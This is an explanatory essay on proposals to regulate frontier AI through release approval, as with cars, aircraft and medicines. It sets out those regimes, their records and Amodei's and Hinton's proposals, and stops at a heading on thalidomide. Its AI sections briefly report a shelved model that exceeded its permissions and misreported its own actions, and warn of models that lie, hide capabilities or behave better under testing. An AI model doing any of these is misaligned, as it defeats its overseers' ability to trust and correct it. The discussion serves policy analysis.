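# Regulating AI like cars, aircraft or medicine, and the case for slowing its development

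## What does it mean to regulate AI like a car, an aircraft or a medicine?

Governments regulate cars, aircraft and medicines because badly made ones can kill people, but they do it in different ways. In the United States, a carmaker declares that its cars meet the federal safety standards, and the regulator checks afterwards (self-certification). The aviation regulator must approve an aircraft design before any aircraft of that design may carry passengers (type certification). A new medicine may not go on sale until a regulator has reviewed evidence about it and approved it (pre-market approval). Over the past decade, lawyers, scientists and eventually the heads of AI companies have proposed similar rules for some AI systems. Some of them also want to slow AI development, which is a separate proposal, though people often confuse the two in public debate.

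### How a frontier model is made and released

The current proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They cost a great deal to train, and only a few companies, called developers, build them. A model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training process sets, whereas an engineer writes an ordinary program line by line. The model first practices predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing, and the process adjusts the weights slightly after each error. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the process strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. The computation used in training can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), so many proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, to identify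 the models they should cover.

Developers never write a code of conduct into a model's weights. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of the field, made this point in an October 2026 interview when his host asked why developers can't just program a model never to harm people. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports his explanation that a model learns lying and manipulation from human text along with everything else. The rewards used later in training may teach it to behave well, or may only teach it what passes the test.

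Developers test a model before release by giving it exams and simulated jobs, and by paying people to try to make it misbehave. Sometimes they bring in an independent evaluator to run its own tests or review theirs. They usually release the model by giving customers access over the internet while keeping the weights on company servers, so they can still change or withdraw it. Some developers publish the weights instead. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies.

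Developers have generally decided for themselves whether a model's test results are good enough. In autumn 2026, OpenAI itself shelved its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after testing. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become better at sustained, difficult work but fell short in keeping to its permissions and reporting its own actions, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). Release rules would give someone outside the company a say in such decisions.

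### The four harms

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, lists four dangers that the tests should look for. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. His list is a convenient guide to what the proposals are about.

Biological weapons are a concern because a model might give attackers the expert guidance they lack. Amodei thinks severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than digital ones, since attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the death toll could be far greater. He has the most evidence for the danger of cyberattacks. Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models, showed that frontier models could make it possible to disrupt banks and critical infrastructure.

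Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. According to Huxiu, Hinton thinks an off switch is not enough, because a model might hide what it can do or behave better in testing than in use.

Automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems, does not harm anyone directly, but Amodei includes it because it could bring on the other three faster. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems design their own successors. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that in September 2026 Hinton, his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating this research could set off an "intelligence explosion", a self-reinforcing surge in capability. According to Huxiu, they also conceded that the evidence was preliminary and that the process could be held back by shortages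 of computing power or data, the length of training runs and research tasks that are hard to automate.

Amodei wants any power to block a model confined to the four risks so that officials cannot use it to reward friends or punish opponents. He also worries about job losses and state surveillance, but he proposes tax measures and civil liberties law for those.

### Acting before release or after it

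Regulation can act before or after a product reaches the public. Testing requirements and pre-market approval come before, while lawsuits, fines and post-market surveillance come after. Post-market surveillance means monitoring a product once it is on sale, with duties to report harm and powers to recall or restrict the product. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2024) uses "approval regulation" for a system that sets a minimum of experiments and makes a government licence depend at least partly on carrying them out. Medicine regulation is the standard example, although it also continues after a drug goes on sale. Merlin Stein, a researcher who has studied the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a model for AI, agreed in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* that riskier and more novel products undergo more testing and monitoring.

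Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice, made a clear case for acting early. His blog post *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2016) proposed an agency that could keep especially complex and risky algorithms off the market until trials had proved them safe and effective. His law review article of the same title (Tutt, 2017) gave the full argument. It starts from machine learning, where engineers supply data and a goal and the computer works out the procedure. Engineers then struggle to predict when the procedure will fail, or to explain a failure afterwards. IBM's Watson, for example, answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities while beating the human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and its programmers could only guess why.

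Tutt argued that courts would respond too slowly. Buyers cannot judge an opaque product, and victims will find it hard to trace an injury to a responsible person. An algorithm may also cause rare but severe accidents, so a bad record takes a long time to build up. Careful design and testing could prevent many of these harms, while lawsuits can only compensate victims afterward.

Tutt also set out the case against a federal agency. American injury law, made state by state, had adapted reasonably well to the automobile, and critics accuse federal agencies of tunnel vision, of setting priorities by what is in the news and of treating similar risks differently. He thought a well-designed agency could avoid those faults as well as the states could. That is more a judgement about institutions than a finding, and the records of the car, aircraft and drug regulators are the obvious place to check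 it.

### Release, development and use

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating all restrictions on AI as the same. A restriction on release, for example, lets a developer train any model it likes but requires approval before customers get access.

A limit on development governs what a company does internally, so it would bind even a developer that never sold anything. For example, in *We must pressure AI companies*, Mark Brakel (2026), policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement. A slowdown, which is a deliberate reduction in the pace at which frontier models become more capable, is also a limit on development, as is a pause, which temporarily reduces that pace to zero.

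Rules for particular uses govern what people do with a model rather than the model itself. Tutt considered an approach in which the road safety regulator would handle self-driving cars and the aviation regulator would handle drones. He objected that the same algorithm might some day drive a car and fly an aircraft, and the two agencies could then reach different conclusions about it. Rules on use can coexist with requirements that models must meet before release. In one essay, Amodei calls for both testing frontier models before release and banning fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement.

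The older regimes sometimes cross these boundaries. Under American drug law, a company needs the regulator's clearance to begin trials in people, well before the drug goes on sale. So regulating AI "like a medicine" could mean requiring approval only for release, or at points during development as well, and anyone who uses the phrase ought to specify which.

### From self-driving cars to frontier models

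The early proposals were designed for particular kinds of machines. Tutt suggested that a self-driving system might have to be as safe per mile as a typical vehicle driven in 2012, and that the agency could approve a cruise-control algorithm for highways only, with penalties for using it elsewhere. Also in 2017, the philosophers David Danks and Alex John London argued in *Regulating Autonomous Systems* that fixed standards suit such machines badly because the machines' behaviour depends so much on their surroundings. They recommended approval in stages, as with drugs, from simulation to limited trials and then to wider use under continued monitoring. In both schemes the regulator would approve a system for a stated purpose.

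General-purpose models changed what a regulator would have to approve. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. The licence would cover the work itself, whatever the product's eventual use, so his proposal falls somewhere between a release gate and a control on development. Libertarian critics quickly complained that he wanted an "FDA-style agency". Carpenter (2024) took their alarm as perhaps the best evidence that people were seriously considering the idea, and asked whether the phrase meant a screening process, a licence, or simply any regulation at all. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had already examined what the FDA's methods could offer for overseeing large general-purpose models.

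### Why Amodei changed his position

Until recently Anthropic's chief executive did not support binding rules of this sort. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 he could see that AI might one day help make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but not what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then could have produced paperwork while missing the real dangers. He had seen this happen on a smaller scale with Anthropic's voluntary safety rules. When a company fixes its requirements in advance, he writes, the ones that hardly matter may well take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. A statute is also much harder to amend than a company's own policy. Legislation faced a political obstacle too, because most legislators then saw AI as another consumer app.

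He settled on transparency. Developers would publish their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, and legislators could later use that evidence to write precise laws. Anthropic supported transparency bills of this kind in California and New York in 2025 and in Illinois early in 2026.

Amodei now thinks the risks have arrived, and his main evidence is Mythos Preview. He also argues that Congress can take several years to act, while he expects that one or two more years of progress at the present rate would probably bring AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He therefore wants models above a compute threshold to undergo mandatory testing by a qualified third party, either a government agency or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed unacceptable risk. Anthropic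 published a more detailed legislative proposal alongside the essay.

His reasoning is stronger for some of the four harms than for others. For cyberattacks, he can point to an existing model. He writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that risks from AI autonomy may not be far behind. His earlier objection, that rules written too soon tend to miss their target, still applies to dangers that are only forecasts. For those, the main change is that he now thinks less time remains, so a reader who expects slower progress could accept everything he writes about Mythos Preview and still prefer a narrower law.

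Amodei compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, but he chose the Federal Aviation Administration as the regulator to copy. That choice is also telling, because elsewhere in the essay he complains that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he wants a faster process for the medicines he expects AI to discover.

### Hinton's proposal, and what a release gate leaves out

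Hinton did choose the drug regulator, arguing on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* on 6 October 2026 that a company cannot simply invent a drug and start selling it. It must first convince the FDA, which he said costs around a billion dollars, and he thought AI should face at least that requirement, IT之家 reported. Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, covered the proposal for *Entrepreneur* two days later. Hinton guessed that perhaps one or two years remained before matters became much worse, but he called this speculation. The same week, Rao (2026), in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*, described a *Financial Times* article by one of the field's "godfathers" that compared AI to medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Rao also noted that the White House showed little interest.

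Hinton's position shows why rules for releasing AI should be considered separately from the pace of its development. Wood (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* that Hinton had joined the calls to slow AI down in September. But in the October interview, he rejected the choice between racing ahead and stopping altogether. According to Huxiu, he suggested that regulation should work more like a car's steering wheel than its brakes. A person can consistently want an approval rule, a slower pace, or both.

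Any rule that begins at release would come too late to address a danger Hinton described in the same interview. The host asked whether a model that a company had judged too dangerous to publish might escape anyway. Hinton replied that a stored file does nothing by itself, and that the danger starts when the company runs the model to test it.

Requiring approval before release delays a product by the weeks or months that testing takes, but the developer can train its next model during that time. Unless the law also covers internal use, the developer can use the unreleased model to help with that research. How much an approval rule would slow AI development therefore depends on how much developers need the income from each release to fund the next model, and on whether legislators extend the rule to internal use.

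## How do regulators make cars, aircraft and medicines safe?

Self-certification of cars, type certification of aircraft and pre-market approval of medicines differ in when the regulator steps in and who has to prove what. To show how, this section follows a new car, a new airliner and a new pill from design to public use.

### A new car in the United States

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966 to reduce deaths and injuries on the roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces the Act and writes federal safety standards, which set minimum performance for parts such as brakes, tyres, lights and seat belts, and for how well a car protects the people inside it in a crash. According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), each standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. In practice, "objective"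 means that another laboratory could repeat the test, so a rule that cars must be "reasonably safe" would not qualify. A repeatable test might involve driving a car into a barrier at a set speed and measuring the forces on a dummy.

Carmakers decide how to show that a new model meets the standards. NHTSA encourages them to run the tests described in the standards but does not require it. In a December 2020 notice, NHTSA (2020) restated its long-held position that the official test procedures set out how the agency itself tests cars. A company can therefore rely on other evidence, such as simulation, as long as the car would pass if NHTSA tested it.

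The company then fixes a label beside the driver's door certifying that the car conforms to all applicable standards, and no official countersigns it. By statute, a company may not issue the certificate if reasonable care would give it reason to know that the certificate is materially false or misleading. The company has little else to file. It must identify itself to NHTSA within 30 days of starting production and explain its vehicle identification numbers, normally 60 days before the first sale. Those numbers let the company and the agency trace the affected cars in a recall.

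NHTSA checks cars after they go on sale. It buys them from dealers, tests them against the standards and publishes the results, as NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* explains. It also looks for defects, and does not need to show that the company broke a standard. This matters because nobody can write a standard for every fault in advance. NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, a booklet for owners, defines a safety defect as a problem that poses an unreasonable risk and may exist across a group of vehicles of the same design. Steering parts that snap and accelerators that stick both count, but a faulty radio does not. NHTSA tells drivers that software faults count on the same terms as mechanical ones.

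An investigation usually starts with complaints from owners and the reports of deaths, injuries and damage claims that manufacturers must submit. NHTSA's defects office, which has more than 90 staff, sets no minimum number of complaints for opening an investigation. Staff compare the number and severity of reports with how many of the vehicles exist and how long they have been on the road. If they suspect a trend, they open a preliminary evaluation, which the agency aims to finish within eight months. It aims to finish a fuller engineering analysis within 18 months. If a panel of experts from across the agency agrees there is a safety defect, NHTSA asks the company for a recall and can order one if the company refuses.

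The company may challenge the order in a federal court, where the agency has the burden of proof. So a dangerous car may stay on sale for a long time while officials build their case. Most recalls never reach court, because manufacturers begin them voluntarily. A company that concludes it has sold a defective car must tell NHTSA within five working days, write to the owners and then repair the car, replace it or refund the price, all at its own expense. It can face civil penalties if it fails to report the defect.

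### The same car in Europe

To sell the model in the European Union, the carmaker must follow a different procedure. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) requires a national approval authority to certify the vehicle type before sale. The company chooses one authority in one member state and submits a folder of drawings, data and other information. If that authority refuses, the company cannot apply for approval of the same type in another member state. Once an authority approves the type, the other member states must normally let it onto their markets.

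The authority designates testing laboratories, called technical services, to test representative vehicles. Where a rule allows a range of test conditions, the laboratories may choose any value in the range, which makes it harder for a company to tune a car to one known test. The laboratories and the authority can also demand access to the car's software and algorithms. The regulation bans designs, like the one Volkswagen used to pass emissions tests, that make a car meet the rules during testing but break them in normal driving.

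European officials must also refuse to approve a vehicle type that presents a serious risk to safety, even if it meets every written requirement. NHTSA could act against such a car only after sale, through its power over defects.

Checks continue after approval. The approval authority inspects production at least once every three years, unless a more specific rule sets another interval, and the maker must report any change to the details it originally filed. The authority then decides whether to update the paperwork, repeat some tests or require a new approval. A separate market surveillance authority tests vehicles on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 new registrations. A country that registers two million vehicles a year must therefore run at least 50 tests, ten of them on emissions. The European Commission also tests cars. If it hires a technical service for this, it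 cannot use the one that did the original approval test.

"Regulating AI like cars" could therefore mean letting the developer certify its own model, as in the American system, or having an outside laboratory examine the model before release, as in the European one.

### A new airliner

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately approves an aircraft's design, the factory's production system and each aircraft that leaves the factory.

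The type certificate covers the design. The manufacturer and the FAA first settle which standards apply, and if the design has a feature the rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The manufacturer must then show through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design complies. For example, the structure must hold for three seconds under one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and everyone in a full cabin must be able to get out within 90 seconds using only half the exits. FAA's *Original Design Approval Process* divides the design work into five phases, while FAA's *How it Works* lists seven for the fuller process that ends with both type and production certificates.

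A new airliner commonly takes five to nine years to certify. An application for a large transport aircraft remains effective for five years unless the company shows when applying that it needs longer, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the federal rules. The limit discourages a company from locking in the standards in force when it applies and finishing the design much later. Major changes to a certified design need their own approval, often through a supplemental type certificate.

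A type certificate does not by itself allow anyone to operate an aircraft, according to *Airworthiness*, a certification textbook from GlobalSpec. The manufacturer also needs permission to produce copies of the design. The FAA audits the factory's quality system before granting this permission, and the holder can then obtain airworthiness certificates for the aircraft it builds without further demonstration, according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, define an airworthiness approval as certifying that an aircraft matches its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. An aircraft with a sound design can still lose its airworthiness through poor maintenance.

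### How often an aircraft system may fail

Car standards mostly specify tests that a vehicle must pass. Aircraft standards do this too, but for systems such as flight controls and electrical power the FAA also asks how often a failure may happen, and the answer depends on how bad the consequences would be. The agency updated these requirements for large aircraft in FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule. An accompanying guidance document, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets out this scale:

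| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to do their tasks properly, a few people seriously hurt or killed | About 1 in 10 million flight hours |
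| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion flight hours |

The last figure comes from a target for the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours caused by system failures. It assumes that a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and divides the allowance equally among them, so each condition should occur less than once in a billion hours.

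Suppose that 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 375 million hours in all. A catastrophic failure condition exactly at the one-in-a-billion limit would occur about 0.4 times on average in the life of that fleet. This fits the FAA's description of such a failure as one that is not anticipated during the entire operational life of the type. But if all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit, the fleet would be expected to have nearly 40 accidents. The one-in-a-billion figure therefore applies to a single way of failing, and it is a mistake to quote it as the safety level of a whole airliner.

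No manufacturer can fly a prototype for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the failure rates of the parts. If a main pump and a backup pump each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. The result depends heavily on that independence. A fire that destroys both pumps counts as a single failure, and the FAA does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks it is.

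Hidden failures can also make the calculation wrong. If the backup pump can fail without anyone noticing and mechanics test it only every 1,000 hours, there is about a one in 100 chance that it is already dead just before a test. The chance of losing both pumps in the next hour is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the limit. The FAA wants designers to eliminate hidden failures where practical and otherwise to shorten the time they can last. One accepted method is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks below one in 1,000, so mechanics would have to test this pump every 100 hours.

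The FAA treats probability calculations as a supplement to engineering judgement. A calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is sufficiently improbable. The agency does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of mistakes by pilots and mechanics. Complex software raises a similar difficulty, because nobody can test every state it might enter. Manufacturers instead use what the FAA calls development assurance, which means specifying, reviewing and verifying each stage of the work to find errors. The worse the consequences of a malfunction, the more rigorous that process must be. Aviation regulators therefore already rely partly on evidence about how engineers built complex software.

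### Who checks the aircraft

The FAA does not have enough engineers to examine every drawing and witness every test, and the manufacturer's staff often know the design better than officials do. Federal law therefore lets the agency delegate much of the checking. Large manufacturers hold an Organization Designation Authorization, under which selected employees, still paid by the company, act for the FAA when they review test plans, witness tests and decide whether parts of the design comply. The FAA supervises the arrangement and chooses which decisions to keep for itself.

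Under delegation, unlike American self-certification of cars, the government still issues the certificate and can take back any task it has delegated. But employees may come under pressure to approve their employer's design. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Congress tightened the rules in 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who do this work, and managers who interfere with them can face penalties. It must also validate a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating findings that depend on those assumptions.

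### Pilots, accidents and near misses

Aviation regulators vet pilots and airlines as well as aircraft. An American airline pilot generally needs 1,500 hours of flying experience, although some military and university training routes require fewer. Pilots also need a medical certificate, a rating for the type of airliner they fly and regular checks in a simulator. The airline must hold an operating certificate and follow an approved maintenance programme. By contrast, an ordinary driver can buy any car on the market.

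If the aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. The board has been fully independent of the transport department since 1975, so it can criticise the FAA as freely as it criticises a manufacturer or an airline. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. The transport department must respond formally to its recommendations within 90 days. The board lets the manufacturer and the airline contribute technical staff, but not their lawyers or insurers. Courts may not use the board's accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which helps to separate finding the cause from assigning blame.

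Most errors do not end in a crash, and regulators would never hear about many of them if pilots feared punishment. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, and it removes names before sharing the lessons. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, although the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The FAA gave the job to NASA because people are more willing to admit mistakes to an agency that cannot take away their licence.

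Aircraft manufacturers must report certain serious failures to the FAA within 24 hours of identifying them. If the agency finds an unsafe condition likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or modify them. It can also ground the whole fleet.

### A new medicine

A drug company can invent a new blood-pressure pill and test it on cells and animals without the FDA's approval, but it needs the agency's clearance to test the pill on people. The company submits an investigational new drug application with its laboratory and animal results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold", which it can also do at any later point.

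An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, must also approve the trial, and participants must give informed consent. During the trial, the company must tell the FDA within 15 days about any suspected side effect that is serious and unexpected, or within seven days if it is also fatal or life-threatening. The FDA regulates drug trials as well as drug sales because a trial exposes people to the danger it is meant to measure. NHTSA has no comparable power over a carmaker's crash tests.

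Human testing normally has three phases. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, and researchers study how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients, and researchers look for early evidence that the drug works and for common short-term risks. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand patients and has to provide enough information to weigh the benefits against the risks and write instructions for doctors. Each phase exposes more people only after the previous one has given some reassurance. The company usually meets the FDA before phase 3 to discuss the design, since a badly designed trial could waste years.

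The law requires "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled investigations that the drug does what the company claims. Researchers usually assign patients at random to the new drug or a comparison treatment, and where possible neither the patients nor their doctors know who got which. Otherwise the company might credit the drug with improvements that would have happened anyway.

The FDA has traditionally expected two convincing trials before approving a drug. By the usual statistical convention, a useless drug has about a one in 40 chance of looking beneficial in a single trial, and so about a one in 1,600 chance of looking beneficial in both of two independent trials. Since 1997 the law has also allowed the agency to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. For some serious diseases, it can grant accelerated approval based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, and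 require the company to confirm the benefit afterwards.

### Approving the medicine and watching it afterwards

The company sends all of this to the FDA in a new drug application, which must include the unfavourable results. The agency's statisticians often reanalyse the data on individual patients, and its inspectors may visit the factory and the hospitals that ran the trials. The agency sometimes asks a committee of outside experts for advice, which it does not have to follow. Accepting an application for review takes about 60 days. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA then aims to decide within ten months, or six months for a priority drug. At this stage, a drug is not approved just because the agency has not replied, so the burden stays on the company.

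When the FDA decides whether to approve a drug, it weighs the benefits against the risks and has no fixed limit on harm like the one for aircraft systems. A cancer drug that makes most patients ill may be worth approving if it adds years to their lives, while a headache pill with the same side effects would not be. The FDA considers how serious the disease is, what treatments already exist, how strong and certain the benefits are, and whether doctors can manage the risks. Two competent reviewers could reach different conclusions from the same data.

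The FDA approves a drug for particular uses and must also approve its label, which lists those uses, the doses and the known dangers. Doctors may legally prescribe the drug for other uses, but the company generally may not promote it for them. The company must apply again to add a use to the label or make a major change to how it manufactures the drug.

Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people will probably not include any cases. The company must therefore keep collecting reports after approval and tell the FDA about serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days. Doctors and patients can report problems too, and the agency searches insurance claims and medical records for patterns. If it finds a new danger, it can require further studies, stronger warnings or restrictions on who may prescribe the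 drug.

The FDA can also withdraw a drug's approval, but it must normally offer the company a hearing first. The health secretary can suspend approval immediately if there is an imminent hazard to the public. Companies often take a drug off the market themselves once the FDA has made its concerns clear.

### The lighter route for medical devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk and does not put them all through this process. Most of the simplest devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale. Makers of the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves, generally need pre-market approval based on scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials. Infusion pumps and many other moderate-risk devices belong to the class in between.

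The maker of a moderate-risk medical device usually has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise new questions about safety or effectiveness, and the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. Laboratory tests can often show this, so many devices reach the market without a new clinical trial. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. Most medical devices that use AI have taken this route in the United States.

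Equivalence makes sense for small improvements to a familiar product. But a company may compare its device with one that entered the market the same way, and after several such steps, the newest device may be quite unlike the last one that anybody tested thoroughly. A device with no suitable predecessor can take a separate route called De Novo if its risks are low or moderate. The maker then has to justify the device on its own evidence, and later companies can compare their devices with it.

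Rules about changes matter more for software, because a company can alter it long after the sale. Since 2022 the law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with a medical device. The maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and can then make them without a new application as long as it follows the plan.

The table compares the main American procedures, leaving out the lighter route for devices.

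| | Cars | Aircraft | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rules | Making a car for sale, with no approval needed | Seeking to put a new design into service | The first test on people, and then sale |
| Who tests | The manufacturer, with later spot checks by NHTSA | The manufacturer, with checks by the FAA and authorised company employees | The company, in trials that the FDA has allowed to proceed |
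| Standard of proof | Compliance with objective standards, certified with reasonable care | Compliance with detailed standards, with rarer failures required where the harm is worse | Substantial evidence that the drug works, and benefits that outweigh its risks |
| Who decides | The manufacturer before sale, NHTSA and the courts afterwards | The FAA, which delegates many individual findings | The FDA |
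| Time taken | No wait for approval; targets of 8 and 18 months for the two main stages of a defect investigation | Commonly five to nine years for a new airliner | 30 days before human trials, several years of trials, then about 8 to 12 months of review |
| Powers after sale | Recall orders and civil penalties | Mandatory repairs, grounding and loss of certificates | New warnings, further studies, restrictions and withdrawal |

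## What have those regimes achieved, and what have they cost?

Driving, flying and taking medicines have become much safer since governments began to regulate them closely. But engineering, roads and medical care improved over the same decades, so a fall in deaths after a new law does not show that the law caused it. Researchers have tried, with mixed success, to isolate the effect of regulation. They have also tried to estimate how much money it costs, how much delay it causes and how many products never appeared because of it.

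### Lives saved by safer cars

About 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven, the second-lowest rate on record, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). The rate was about 5.5 in 1966, when Congress passed the vehicle safety act. Better roads and faster ambulances also helped lower the rate, so NHTSA estimates the effect of vehicle improvements separately.

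Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* explains how NHTSA estimates the number of lives saved by safety features. Agency researchers compare deaths in cars built just before and just after a model gained a feature. If 1,000 drivers would die in frontal collisions in cars with 1960 technology, energy-absorbing steering columns would cut the deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Three-point seat belts would cut those by 42%, to 510, and air bags would cut the remainder by about a quarter, to 381. NHTSA applies this calculation in reverse to crash records. For every 381 belted drivers who die in frontal collisions in modern cars, it infers that the three features saved another 619.

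Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, estimated that vehicle safety features saved more than 860,000 lives between 1968 and 2019. They attributed 552,174 of these, or 64%, to federal standards and the rest to features that manufacturers added voluntarily. All the features together cost about $1 trillion in higher prices and extra fuel, against benefits of $17.3 trillion. Most of the benefit is the value the researchers placed on life and health, while avoided economic losses, such as medical bills, lost work and damaged property, made up $3.7 trillion. NHTSA's press release, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credited the standards with all 860,000 lives, including those the agency's own researchers had attributed to voluntary features.

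Even the 64% depends on the debatable assumption that, without a rule, the share of new cars with a feature would have stopped growing. If 30% of new cars had the feature just before NHTSA proposed requiring it, the researchers count 30% as voluntary in every later year and credit the rule with the other 70%. Manufacturers might well have added the feature to more cars without the rule, especially once buyers could compare crash ratings. IIHS, an American road safety institute that has run its own crash tests since 1995, credits both federal standards and consumer ratings for safer cars.

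Kahane estimates that seat belts accounted for 15,485 of the 27,621 lives saved in 2012, but belts only work if people wear them. The steepest rise in lives saved, from about 4,800 in 1984 to 11,300 in 1988, came when states began to require belt use. NHTSA's figures are therefore good evidence that the equipment saves lives, but much weaker evidence of how many people would have died without federal standards.

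### Do safer cars make people drive worse?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the standards had not reduced road deaths. He thought that people who feel safer drive faster and take more risks, which shifts some of the danger from those inside the car to pedestrians and cyclists. He used data from 1947 to 1965 to predict what the death rate would have been without the standards, and found that the actual rate up to 1972 was no lower. But with this method, any error in the prediction is counted as an effect of regulation. His comparison also covers years when many older cars were still on the road and few Americans wore seat belts.

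Later researchers had a better test, because states passed seat belt laws at different times. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared belt use and deaths across the states and found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, with no significant sign that it made people drive more dangerously. The benefit was considerably smaller than NHTSA had assumed. Racing drivers do seem to respond as Peltzman expected. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) found that NASCAR drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, though not enough to cancel the benefit.

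### Safer flying, and the Boeing 737 MAX

Between 1968 and 1977, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings of commercial flights worldwide. From 2018 to 2022, one died for every 13.7 million, according to a study by Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra (reported in Fortune, 2025). That makes flying about 39 times safer, and the risk has roughly halved every decade, according to MIT News.

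Nobody can compare this record with that of an unregulated airline industry. Barnett mainly credits technology, such as collision-avoidance systems, according to newmobility.news' *MIT* (2024). Yet the effects of regulation and technology are hard to separate, since Congress ordered American airlines to install those systems after a 1986 mid-air collision over a Los Angeles suburb. The study also found a far higher risk of death in a large group of mostly poorer countries. Airlines there fly many of the same certified designs, so design approval cannot explain the whole improvement. Training, maintenance and the supervision of airlines probably matter a great deal too.

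The worst recent failure of aircraft certification involved the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and 189 people died. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 157 more.

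Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. It therefore rated a malfunction in normal flight as "major" on the FAA's scale, not "catastrophic". A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design in which one bad sensor could bring down the aircraft. Boeing also made the software much more powerful during development, without the knowledge of important FAA officials. The agency had delegated much of its work on the system to Boeing employees. In 2020 investigators for a House of Representatives committee blamed Boeing for withholding information and the FAA for poor oversight.

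The FAA's response to the first crash was arguably a worse failure. The agency estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It told pilots how to respond to a malfunction but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. It grounded the fleet only after the second crash, after most other countries had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

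The company supplied the crucial assumption about pilots, and nobody independent tested it before the plane carried passengers. Delegation alone does not explain the disaster, because the FAA had delegated work to manufacturers throughout the decades in which flying became safer.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

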